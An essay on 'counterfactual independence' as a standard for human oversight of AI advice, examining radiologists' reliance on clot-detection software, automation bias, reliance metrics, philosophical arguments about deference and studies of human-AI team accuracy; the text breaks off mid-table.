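# Counterfactual independence as a standard for human oversight of AI advice

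## What it means to oversee AI advice

In many organisations, an AI system now recommends a decision and a person makes it. A judge gets a risk score before ruling on parole, a hiring manager gets a ranking of applicants, and a radiologist gets a scan with a region already marked. Part of the person's job is to catch the system's mistakes. Counterfactual independence is a proposed standard for deciding whether the person's approval counts as oversight or adds nothing to the system's output.

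In an ordinary radiology case, a patient arrives short of breath, and a doctor orders a CT scan to look for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. An AI system analyses the scan and flags a clot. The radiologist opens the images with the flag already on the screen and clicks "agree".

The click shows at least that someone with the authority to reject the finding let it stand. The radiologist may have found the clot without help from the flag, gone straight to the marked region and confirmed what was there, or accepted the flag because the last fifty were right. The record looks the same in each case. Disagreement at least attracts attention. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, a trade-press report on a radiology congress, mentions a "reject AI" button and the unsettled question of how much follow-up a click on it calls for.

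Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists around the time a large hospital network introduced one such system. The software either flags a scan or doesn't as it enters the reading queue. Flagged scans move to the top under a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region, while the others keep their place and get a grey marker. The researchers took the radiologists' conclusions from their written reports, which are better evidence than clicks. The reports agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it did not.

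The rarity of clots can by itself produce a gap like the one between those figures, so the gap alone does not show that radiologists defer more to a no than to a yes. Suppose that 100 scans in 1,000 contain a clot. Two readers who never see each other's work each correctly read 90% of the scans with clots and 90% of those without, and their errors are unrelated. The first reader reports a clot on 180 scans, half of them wrongly, and the second agrees on 90 of those, or 50%. The first reader calls the other 820 scans clear, and the second agrees on 730 of those, or 89%.

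Changes over time are no easier to interpret. Radiologists in the hospital network rejected 30% of the AI's flagged clots in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists either learned when the flags were right or gradually gave up checking, but they cannot tell which from their data. The researchers also had data on how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the alerts. Those who did so rarely and those who did so most often both agreed with flagged clots 81% of the time. The researchers think the first group was bypassing the system and the second was actively vetting it.

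The radiologist's unaided judgement is missing from all of this. It is what they conclude, or would conclude, about the case without seeing the AI's advice, and normal working practice tends to keep them from ever forming it. *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a consultation draft from the Royal College of Radiologists, includes a standard under which the AI's analysis must be ready before the human reader starts. The draft has a different rule for trainees, who should be able to form their own interpretation first, with the AI's markings on a layer that the software can hide and reveal later. The reason given is that nobody can unsee markings embedded permanently in the image.

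### Advice and action, approval and supervision

Advice here means any AI output that takes effect only through a person's decision, such as a score, a flag, a draft diagnosis or a recommended criminal sentence. The overseer is the person who receives the advice and has the authority to accept, change or reject it. Other systems act without waiting for a decision. In an automated warehouse, for example, robots pick items while an operator watches a dashboard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that use tools and pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

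A computer might carry out its suggestion only once someone approves it, or it might give someone thirty seconds to veto the suggestion before going ahead. People often describe both arrangements as having a "human in the loop", although the person contributes something different in each. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose distinguishing them by whether the process would still yield a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is a gate, and Baum and Laux keep the phrase "in the loop" for that role. If it would, but the person can stop or change the decision, the person is a switch, or "on the loop". Baum and Laux regard this as a difference in kind, whereas older scales of automation put the two designs on adjacent levels, with slightly more machine authority in one than in the other.

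By this test the radiologist is a gate if no report can go out without their signature. But a gate need not contribute any judgement. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without looking is still causally necessary for every decision. Baum and Laux therefore do not count an approval click as oversight. They define a human overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system and who is in a position to intervene to reduce the risks substantially. Such a person is by definition a switch, but may also be a gate.

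That overlap is normal with AI advice, since the radiologist who signs the report is usually also the only person in a position to notice the AI's mistakes. Baum and Laux see this as a conflict because a person who has to keep a process moving is badly placed to stand back from it. They suggest adding a second layer of people who review patterns across many cases, and software that flags disagreements between the front-line user and an independent benchmark. People ordinarily use the word "oversight" more loosely than Baum and Laux do, and the overseer whose independence is in doubt is nearly always the front-line user.

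The gate test checks what happens to the output when the person is removed from the process, while counterfactual independence checks what happens to the person's conclusion when the AI is removed. An organisation can pass the gate test on every case it handles without knowing how it would do on the counterfactual independence test.

### Anchoring, automation bias and deskilling

Anchoring is the pull of a judgement towards a value or answer seen beforehand. It does not depend on trust in the source. A radiologist who distrusts the software may still start from its heat map and adjust from there. An anchored overseer still forms a judgement, but it is closer to the advice than it would have been if they had not seen the advice first.

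Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself. It includes both missing a problem because the system raised no alarm and following a false alarm. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act names.

Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after working with automation. Unlike the first two effects, which occur within a single case, it builds up over months or years. A radiologist who could read these scans alone when the department installed the software may no longer be able to.

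### The standard and the worry behind it

Under the standard of counterfactual independence, oversight of AI advice is meaningful only if the overseer could have reached the conclusion without the AI. The worry behind the standard is that a human's approval may not add a second judgement. A hospital that has an AI reading of a scan and a radiologist's approval believes it has two judgements, but it has only one if the radiologist would have agreed with whatever the AI recommended.

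Philosophers have studied the same problem with human advisers instead of machines. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student cheating in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' papers. Anna has one answer, Beth and Chad have the other, and all three are about equally good at logic. The student then remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth, so the two-to-one majority is less decisive than it seemed. On Barnett's account, the weight of Beth and Chad's agreement depends on whether an observer could have predicted it. If knowing Beth's answer makes Chad's certain in advance, the two answers together carry only as much weight as one.

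A little probability makes the point exact. Once the AI has flagged a clot, the radiologist's approval should change anyone's confidence in the flag only through this ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{flag, clot present})}{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{flag, no clot})}$$

When a radiologist approves an AI's flag of a clot, the odds that the clot is real are multiplied by the radiologist's approval rate for correct flags divided by their approval rate for wrong ones. A radiologist who approves everything has a ratio of 1, so their approval provides no evidence. A radiologist who rejects 12% of flags at random also has a ratio of 1, so a rejection rate alone proves little. One who approves 95% of correct flags and 38% of wrong ones has a ratio of 2.5, so their approval is useful evidence.

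Barnett discusses an objection from the philosopher Lackey, who denies that dependent opinions count for nothing. Chad might have checked Beth's working before copying it, or at least considered whether Beth was a reliable source, and either would give Chad's answer some weight of its own. The objection carries over to AI advice, but there checking the answer adds more than judging the source. A radiologist who checks the marked region adds information about this patient. If the radiologist instead studies the system's track record and decides to trust it, that is a real judgement about the software, but it applies equally to every scan in the queue and so cannot help separate the correct flags from the wrong ones.

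The standard does not perfectly match the worry behind it. A radiologist who can find a clot alone may still approve the software's flag without checking it at the end of a long shift, which meets the wording of the standard but adds nothing. Another may be unable to find a subtle clot in hundreds of images, yet be quite good at judging whether it is real once the software points to it. Who meets the standard therefore depends largely on whether "could have reached the conclusion" refers to reaching this particular answer, having the general ability, rejecting wrong advice, or checking the advice.

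### A label for an idea found in several fields

"Counterfactual independence" is a convenient label rather than an established term. The idea appears under other names, and writers use it for different purposes.

Baum and Laux come closest to the wording of the standard when they distinguish complementary from hybrid intelligence. In complementary intelligence, a person working with a machine could in principle have formed the same judgement independently. In hybrid intelligence, the person could not, because the system's representations partly make up what the person perceives, as when a surgeon sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay. Baum and Laux treat the distinction as a matter of degree. They do not consider hybrid intelligence a defect in itself, but they worry about it in overseers, because effective oversight needs some capacity for assessment that does not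 come from the system being overseen.

Decision analysis uses the same comparison to measure the AI's value. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) defines an AI as having caused a decision if the decision in that instance would have been different without it. A cancer that a clinician finds with the AI but would have missed alone is a "counterfactual true positive", and one that the clinician misses only because of the AI is a "counterfactual false negative". Dependence on the AI is the entire benefit in the first case and the harm in the second. This is awkward for any version of the standard that requires the overseer to reach the same answer with or without the AI, because an AI that never changes a decision has no diagnostic value.

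According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a paper on combining judgements, a person who receives the AI's advice first has to judge whether it is accurate. The paper examines an alternative in which the AI and the person assess each case separately, which preserves the independence that makes a second judgement worth collecting.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), presents a similar idea. It says that a process becomes in effect automated when the operator accepts an output primarily because a machine produced it, though it states that it offers no legal interpretation. No law or regulator's guidance appears to use the phrase "counterfactual independence", and the existing legal wording is more general. UK data protection law refers to "meaningful human involvement", which must be more than a token gesture according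 to *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

### Questions for anyone applying the standard

Anyone writing the standard into a hospital policy, or auditing a department against it, will have to answer these questions in roughly this order.

1. What exactly must the overseer have been able to do without the AI, and on which cases?
2. Is independence worth requiring at all, if overseers who lean on a good system make fewer mistakes?
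3. How can anyone find out what an overseer would have concluded alone, once the advice is on the screen?
4. How far does the advice move people from where they started?
5. Do they reject the advice when it is wrong?
6. Should the person or the AI judge first, and when is a second human opinion worth its cost?
7. What keeps the ability to judge unaided alive in people who seldom have to use it?
8. What wording could a law or contract use, and what evidence would an auditor accept?
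9. What can oversight still mean when the AI reaches conclusions that no person could have worked out?

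## Four meanings of "could have reached it unaided"

When a radiologist approves an AI's flag, the hospital records that decision. Counterfactual independence compares it with a hypothetical one. Two people can agree on the wording of the standard but have different comparisons in mind, so a little notation helps to distinguish the comparisons.

Let $D(0)$ be the decision the overseer would make on a case without advice, and $D(a)$ the decision the same overseer makes on that case after receiving advice $a$. Let $t$ be the right answer and $w$ a wrong piece of advice. If a radiologist would have called a scan clear but reports a clot after the software flags one, $D(0)$ is "clear" and $D(\text{clot})$ is "clot". Normal work records only $D(a)$, so anyone who wants $D(0)$ has to collect it deliberately.

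| Reading | The overseer meets it if | In symbols | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-answer | their decision on this case equals their unaided judgement | $D(a) = D(0)$ | One decision |
| Ability | they can reach correct conclusions on cases of this kind unaided, given stated time and resources | $D(0) = t$ on a large enough share of cases | A person over many cases |
| Wrong-advice | they would have rejected the advice had it been wrong | $D(w) \neq w$ | One decision, but the evidence comes from many |
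| Checking | they can verify the conclusion once they have it, even if they could not have found it | $D(a) = t$ for right and wrong $a$ alike, if they take the time to check | A person over many cases |

### Where the readings disagree

A trainee who cannot read these scans but has to report something guesses that there is a clot, and the software flags one too. If the trainee would have made the same guess without the flag, they meet the same-answer reading but not the ability reading. An experienced radiologist who finds 95% of clots alone may miss this one and correct the report after seeing the flag. They have the ability but fail the same-answer reading, in the kind of case the hospital bought the software for.

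A single percentage is a poor measure of ability. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a paper on statistical evaluation, defines a decision-maker's ability by how they classify cases, which keeps misses and false alarms separate. This matters when the condition is rare. If one scan in ten contains a clot, someone who calls every scan clear is right 90% of the time and would meet a policy that required only 90% unaided accuracy.

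Under the wrong-advice reading, a capable radiologist may still fail by approving flags unchecked when tired. Passing also takes no skill, because a radiologist who distrusts the software enough to reject every flag will reject all the wrong ones. Anyone testing for this therefore also has to count how much correct advice the overseer rejects.

The words "had it been wrong" are also ambiguous. They can mean that the software gave different advice on the same scan, calling it clear when there is a clot. Or they can mean that it gave the same advice on a different scan, flagging a clot when there isn't one. An overseer who has just approved a flag will usually be worried about the second error, and no fact about the scan in front of them can settle that worry, because it concerns another scan. The wrong-advice reading is phrased as a claim about one decision, but the evidence for it has to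 come from how the person handles many similar cases.

Checking can be far easier than finding. An auditor may never spot one duplicate among 40,000 invoices, yet need only a minute to compare two invoices that the software has paired. This auditor meets the checking reading but fails the ability reading. If they don't bother to compare the invoices, they still meet the checking reading but fail the wrong-advice reading. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses a definition that requires a person both to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

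### A thousand cases

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right on 950. The overseer alone would be right on 770 of those 950 and 30 of the other 50, or 800 in total. Under arrangement A, one way of displaying the advice, the overseer is right on 940 of the 950 and 15 of the 50, so their accuracy rises from 80% to 95.5%.

These totals don't show how many individual decisions changed. Calculating that number requires assuming that correct advice never turns a right answer wrong and that wrong advice never turns a wrong answer right. Where the advice was correct, all 770 answers that were already right then stay right, so the advice must have corrected 170 others. Of the 30 cases that the overseer alone would have got right and the AI got wrong, the overseer still gets 15 right, and the advice spoils the other 15.

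Arrangement B has the same overseer and AI, but a different display. The overseer is now right on 930 of the cases the AI gets right and 25 of those it gets wrong.

| AI's advice | Overseer alone | Overseer with advice | Cases in A | Cases in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 770 | 770 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (corrected) | 170 | 160 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | 25 |
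| Wrong | Right | Wrong (spoiled) | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 20 |

In arrangement A, the overseer's decision differs from their unaided judgement in 185 cases, the 170 corrected and the 15 spoiled. Under the same-answer reading, all 185 are failures, although 170 are improvements. The other 815 pass, including 30 that the overseer gets wrong with or without help. Under the ability reading, the overseer scores 80% overall but only 60% on the 50 cases where the AI errs, where the ability is most needed. They reject the wrong advice in 15 of those 50, although alone they would have been right in 30. The table does not show whether the overseer meets the standard under the checking reading, because it covers only what they decided, not what they could have verified with more time.

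Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turn the middle rows of such a table into two rates. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switch to correct advice after starting out wrong. In arrangement A they do so in 170 of 180 cases, or 94%. "Relative self-reliance" is how often they keep a correct first answer against wrong advice, which in arrangement A is 15 of 30 cases, or 50%. In arrangement B the rates are 89% and 83%. The calculation leaves out the 790 cases on which the unaided overseer and the AI agree, because when someone keeps a first answer that matches the advice, nobody can tell which of the two they relied on.

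Real people may be much less willing to take advice than this invented overseer. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with advice. Participants given advice without explanations switched to it only 30% of the time when it was correct and their first answer was wrong. They kept 72% of their correct first answers when the advice was wrong.

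Nobody in a working department has all the figures in the table. The right answer may be unknown, because the decision often determines what anyone can learn afterwards. A parole board does not find out whether a prisoner it refused to release would have reoffended. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* calls this the "selective labels problem". Spoiled decisions are also easier to discover than corrected ones. *When is using AI the rational choice?* gives an illustrative example in which a hospital documents 80% of the cancers it misses because of the AI and 1% of those it finds because of the AI. At those rates, someone working from incident reviews in arrangement A would learn of 12 spoiled decisions and about two corrected ones, and could easily conclude that the advice does more harm than good.

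### Why accuracy does not measure oversight

Arrangements A and B are equally accurate, at 95.5%. The overseer in B catches 25 of the AI's 50 errors, compared with 15 in A, but also rejects ten more pieces of correct advice. Someone who approved everything without looking would score 95%, only half a percentage point lower.

The approval ratio from the previous section does separate them. The overseer approves correct advice at 1.4 times the rate of wrong advice in A and about 2 times in B, so an approval in B is better evidence that the advice is correct. The difference would also matter if the AI's accuracy fell to 80%. If the overseer kept accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice at the same rates, the accuracy of the final decisions would drop to about 85% in A and 88% in B.

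*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) proves the general point for yes-or-no decisions. When an AI is right on 70% of cases, a final accuracy of 70% is compatible with following its advice anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time. If the AI is right on seven of ten cases, someone who approves everything also gets seven right but contributes nothing. Someone who catches all three errors but also overrides three correct recommendations gets seven right too, despite a serious problem with false alarms.

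An intervention can raise accuracy while people catch fewer errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right on 75% of listings. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another, given the fullest display, also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each. Accuracy was 61.8% with the overall verdict alone and 66.9% with the fullest display. People who saw the fullest display accepted correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

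The fall in rejections is the less certain of these results. Mishra and colleagues tested four versions of the display, and the differences among them in how often people rejected wrong advice could have been due to chance. When they pooled everyone who saw the separate verdicts and compared them with everyone who did not, rejection of wrong advice fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. All the participants had the advice from the start, so the experiment shows how often they rejected wrong advice but not how many would have been right without it.

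### Decisions as responses to recommendations

The two-part assumption behind the 185 changed decisions has a formal basis in a model from McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. They treat a recommendation much as a medical trial treats a drug. For a given case, they ask what the same person would decide after a recommendation of "no", after no recommendation, and after a recommendation of "yes". Only one of the three decisions ever happens. (In their own notation a zero stands for a recommendation of "no", so their $D_f(0)$ is not the $D(0)$ used here.)

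Three yes-or-no decisions can combine in eight ways, which McLaughlin and Spiess sort into four types of response.

| Response | $D(\text{no})$ | $D(\text{yes})$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Same as $D(0)$ | Same as $D(0)$ |
| Comply | No | Yes |
| Defy | Yes | No |
| Change | Opposite of $D(0)$ | Opposite of $D(0)$ |

They then assume that a recommendation can move a decision only towards what it recommends. Counting "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, this is:

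$$D(\text{no}) \le D(0) \le D(\text{yes})$$

This assumption, called monotonicity, rules out defying and changing. Both halves of the assumption in the 1,000-case example follow from it. Suppose the right answer is "yes". If the overseer would say "yes" without the AI, a correct recommendation cannot push them to "no", and if they would say "no" without it, a wrong recommendation cannot push them to "yes". Two facts then describe each case: what the overseer decides when the AI recommends nothing, and whether they comply when it recommends something.

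Monotonicity also removes most of the difference between the readings. Suppose the right answer is "yes", the AI wrongly recommends "no", and the overseer says "yes" anyway. Under monotonicity, they would also have said "yes" with correct advice or none. So anyone who would reject wrong advice on a case would also have been right without advice, and would have given the same answer whatever the AI recommended.

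That rules out someone who catches errors by checking. Suppose software marks a shadow on the scan and wrongly labels it a blur from the patient moving. A radiologist who would have scrolled past the shadow now looks at it and sees a clot. They report a clot with either label and a clear scan without the mark, which is the "change" response. McLaughlin and Spiess consider this response counter-intuitive and expect it mainly where the recommendations are badly designed or the person's incentives are perverse. That is plausible for a bare "hire" or "don't hire", but less so for advice that tells people where to look, so monotonicity is not a safe assumption for anyone who relies on the checking reading. If wrong advice can sometimes prompt a right answer, the totals in arrangement A are compatible with anything from 185 to 215 changed decisions.

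McLaughlin and Spiess tested recommendations in an online hiring game with 1,083 people, each of whom decided on 25 invented applicants. Participants knew the role an applicant wanted, the algorithm had the applicant's personality type, and everyone had a chart showing which combinations made a good hire. People without recommendations were right 69.5% of the time. With the algorithm that was most accurate on its own, participants were right 76.2% of the time. They overrode it in about a fifth of cases but did no better than if they had always followed it. All the engineering applicants were good hires, and participants could recognise them by role. Another algorithm ignored these applicants and chose its recommendations to suit the rest. With this algorithm, participants were right 81.6% of the time, better than people or any algorithm could do alone.

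### What "could" has to specify

"Without the AI" can mean that the software is in use but makes no recommendation on this case, or that the department has no such software. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish between these situations because people may learn something from the absence of a recommendation or put more effort into the cases that lack one. They assume that decisions in the first situation are, on average, at least as good as in the second. Deskilling could make this assumption false, since a radiologist who has used the software for years may do worse on a scan without a recommendation than if the department had never had the software.

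McLaughlin and Spiess also let each response depend on how the algorithm makes recommendations in general, how the interface presents them, and how much experience the person has with them. A result about $D(a)$ therefore applies only to a particular design. If the hospital replaces the heat map with a written explanation, it needs a new result.

The standard also needs to specify whose ability counts. A hospital might mean the radiologist who signed the report, the average radiologist on the rota, or any competent specialist. If it means any competent specialist, a department full of people who cannot read the scans alone could still comply. The answer also depends on how much time the person has. A radiologist might find many clots in an hour that they would miss in three minutes, but if the working day allows only three minutes, what they could find in an hour is irrelevant to the oversight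 the patient gets.

Tools and colleagues raise similar problems. Nobody would expect a radiologist to work without image-viewing software, but a policy has to specify whether they may use an older detection program or ask a colleague at the next desk. It also has to specify whether they get the data that only the AI has read. In the hiring game, participants could not see personality types, so they could not have matched the best assisted decisions alone, however good their judgement was. They still supplied information the algorithm did not have. A test that withholds data from the overseer measures the value of the data as well as the person's skill.

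After an error, hindsight distorts judgements about what someone could have found unaided. People who know where the tumour was tend to believe they would have seen it. *When is using AI the rational choice?* describes a malpractice case, with no AI involved, in which the defence argued that a radiologist could have found the cancer only by already knowing its location. The plaintiff won more than $800,000. The paper also predicts that experts will overestimate their unaided accuracy in general, because research has found them overconfident about their own judgement. An overseer's claim that they would have reached the conclusion anyway is therefore weak evidence.

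Finally, the standard has to specify whether the overseer must be able to reach the AI's reasons or only its conclusion. A judge might refuse parole because of a prisoner's recent violence, while the AI recommends refusal because of the prisoner's age and old arrests. The judge would have made the same decision alone, but if the written ruling repeats the AI's reasons, the prisoner will be appealing against an argument that the judge never made and may not accept. A judge who agrees with the recommendation can easily miss this difference. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research showing that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. Where the person affected is entitled to reasons, a test has to cover the overseer's reasons as well as the conclusion.

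## Whether to require independence, and what it costs in accuracy

The most common reason for wanting independent overseers is to catch the AI's errors. The wrong-advice reading expresses this aim directly, but what an overseer has to be able to do depends on the kind of error. When the software flags a clot that isn't there, the radiologist only has to examine the marked region, so meeting the checking reading is enough. When the software misses a clot and calls the scan clear, the radiologist has to read the whole scan to verify that, which is the same work as reading it without the software. A hospital worried about missed clots therefore needs radiologists who meet the ability reading.

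Responsibility for the decision is another reason to require independence. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises an argument by the physicians Parsons and Rodman. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but want clinicians to remain accountable for treatment decisions, which involve weighing a patient's circumstances and accepting risk. But a person can be accountable for a decision without being able to carry out every step that led to it. Doctors routinely answer for treatments they chose using blood tests they could not have run themselves. They do need to judge whether a treatment suits the patient, so responsibility supports the ability reading for the choice of treatment and at most the checking reading for the diagnosis.

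The person affected may also be entitled to reasons, as in the earlier example of refused parole. Whoever signs the refusal then has to understand those reasons, test them against the file and be willing to defend them. This applies the checking reading to the reasons as well as the conclusion.

Finally, a hospital needs a fallback in case the software fails or has to be withdrawn. Only the ability reading meets this need, since there would be no advice to check or reject. The test should allow the time and resources of a real outage, with the usual number of scans and no orange alerts to show which are urgent. However, the hospital needs only enough people with this ability to cover the rota.

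None of these reasons supports the same-answer reading. A radiologist who misses a clot and corrects the report after the software flags it does not meet the standard on that reading, but may still be able to explain the report, answer for it, and work alone the next day if the software goes down.

### The case for deferring

In *The Morality of Freedom*, the legal philosopher Raz (1986) asked when one person should accept another's authority. According to his normal justification thesis, people should follow an authority if doing so makes them more likely to act on the reasons that already apply to them than relying on their own judgment would. Raz was writing mainly about political authority, but the argument also applies to expert advice. A radiologist already has reason to report the clots that are there and no others. If they would do this more reliably by following the software than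 by trusting their own reading, by Raz's test they should follow it.

Raz also argued that a directive should replace the reasons it rests on rather than be weighed alongside them. A radiologist who weighs the software's finding against their own impression will sometimes override it. If the software is more accurate overall and the radiologist cannot tell when it is wrong, those overrides make the reports less accurate.

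Raz's account still leaves some room for oversight, because it lets people disregard a clear mistake, though a clear mistake is not necessarily a large one. If someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum. But an error of several thousand may be impossible to spot without adding everything up again. The checking reading has the same limit, because an overseer who can only check will catch the visible errors, which may not be the most harmful ones.

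Raz also accepted that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. This is plausibly true of the decision whether to have a risky operation, which the patient should make, but it is not true of diagnosing a clot in the patient's lung.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that most of what people know rests on experts they cannot check. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not know how their colleagues arrived at the result. If knowing a result required being able to reach it alone, none of the 99 would know what they had found. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

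Anyone who requires radiologists to judge scans independently of the software therefore has to explain why they may still rely on the laboratory's blood results. The best explanation is that the hospital pays radiologists partly to catch the software's errors, but not to oversee the laboratory. Even if deferring to the software is the best way to form a belief about a scan, a radiologist who defers may not catch the software's errors.

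People can rely on experts without trusting them blindly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, described how a novice can judge experts indirectly, by comparing how well they argue, asking whether other experts agree, and looking at their credentials, interests and track records. Track records can be useful even when the novice lacks the expertise to make the predictions. For example, someone who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still check whether it happens on the predicted day.

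A hospital can collect the same sort of evidence about its software, or about the software and its radiologists together. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose treating a record of a person and an AI together outperforming either alone as evidence that the process is reliable. This evidence would help patients and regulators decide whether to accept conclusions they cannot check themselves. Ferrario and colleagues warn that good overall figures can hide worse results for particular groups, and that nobody knows how accurate the figures remain once the software or its users change.

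Goldman's methods resolve much of the worry about trusting experts, but they leave an overseer with little to do. A track record helps an overseer judge today's scans only if someone has broken it down in enough detail to show, for instance, that the software often fails on patients with a particular implant.

Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, distinguished knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. On Hills's account, someone could learn from a reliable friend that eating meat is wrong and still be unable to explain why. Understanding involves being able to follow an explanation, give one in one's own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case. Hills argued that understanding matters because people have to justify themselves to others and should act for the right reasons. This view of understanding is close to the ability reading,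 but Hills was writing about moral questions and did not object to deferring on ordinary matters of fact.

Many decisions involve both a factual question and a moral one. The chance that a prisoner will reoffend is a matter of fact, and a parole board may do best to take the forecast from an algorithm. How high that chance must be to justify another year in prison is a moral question. Raz, Hills and the argument from responsibility all point towards requiring independence on the moral question and allowing deference on the factual one, provided that the algorithm is better at forecasting than the board.

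### What experiments show about accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. The paper reports differences in performance in standard deviations.

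| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Pair against the better of the two, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Pair against the better of the two, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The advice helped people on average, but not enough to make the pair as good as the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate how results vary by task with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, so the pair did worse than the AI alone. They identified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust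 the AI on it.

The same-answer reading requires overseers to always give their unaided answer, so advice can't improve their accuracy. On these figures, the requirement would have lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on the reviews and 9 on the birds. The other readings let overseers follow good advice, so they don't automatically lower accuracy. They do require money for training and time for checking, and a more suspicious overseer will reject some correct advice along with the wrong.

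A newer analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers experiments with generative AI and had reached 420 papers by October 2026. Human-AI pairs again beat people alone (+0.53) and again fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The update also weakens the encouraging part of the 2024 result, because pairs outperformed people by a wide margin where the AI was the stronger of the two, but not where the person was. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also differ so much that no average can predict the result in a particular department.

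In August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla applied this argument to medicine in an essay in *JAMA*. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that AI already surpasses doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They expect that where AI is consistently better, keeping a doctor involved to correct its errors will make the results worse. Two of them have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI.

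*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports that GPT-4, a model now several generations old, had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning when working alone, while physicians who used it scored 76%. Nearly all the essay's evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and it makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. The American Medical Association takes the opposite view. Its chief executive told Axios that physicians currently have to be in the loop (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

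The physician Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, grants that AI will often outperform doctors once someone has assembled the facts of a case. He had objected that patients usually don't know which facts matter, so a doctor has to draw them out. In a reply that Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI interviewed each patient by online chat and recommended treatment. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations, but their own were worse. The study is better evidence than written cases can provide, though the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations.

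Even in radiology, people can be too independent of AI advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. By one measure the AI was better than 78% of them, but using it did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight.

Human-AI pairs may do better on writing tasks. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings were 4 or higher for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 65% for texts by physicians alone and 53% for texts by AI alone. A physician revising a draft can keep the good sentences and replace the bad ones, but can only accept or reject a yes-or-no recommendation.

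### When an override helps

For yes-or-no decisions, there is an exact condition for when overriding the AI raises accuracy. An override corrects an error if the advice was wrong and creates one if the advice was right, so more than half of the overrides have to be of wrong advice. Let $q$ be the share of cases on which the AI is right, $r_w$ the rate at which the overseer rejects wrong advice, and $r_c$ the rate at which they reject correct advice. Overrides then help only if:

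$$(1-q)\,r_w > q\,r_c \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{r_w}{r_c} > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

If the AI is right 95% of the time, the overseer has to reject wrong advice more than 19 times as often as correct advice. If it is right 99% of the time, they have to do so more than 99 times as often. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the ratio was about 29 in arrangement A and 24 in arrangement B, which is enough at 95% but not at 99%. The table adds the stronger AI to the earlier comparison, with the same rejection rates:

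| AI alone | With overseer A | With overseer B |
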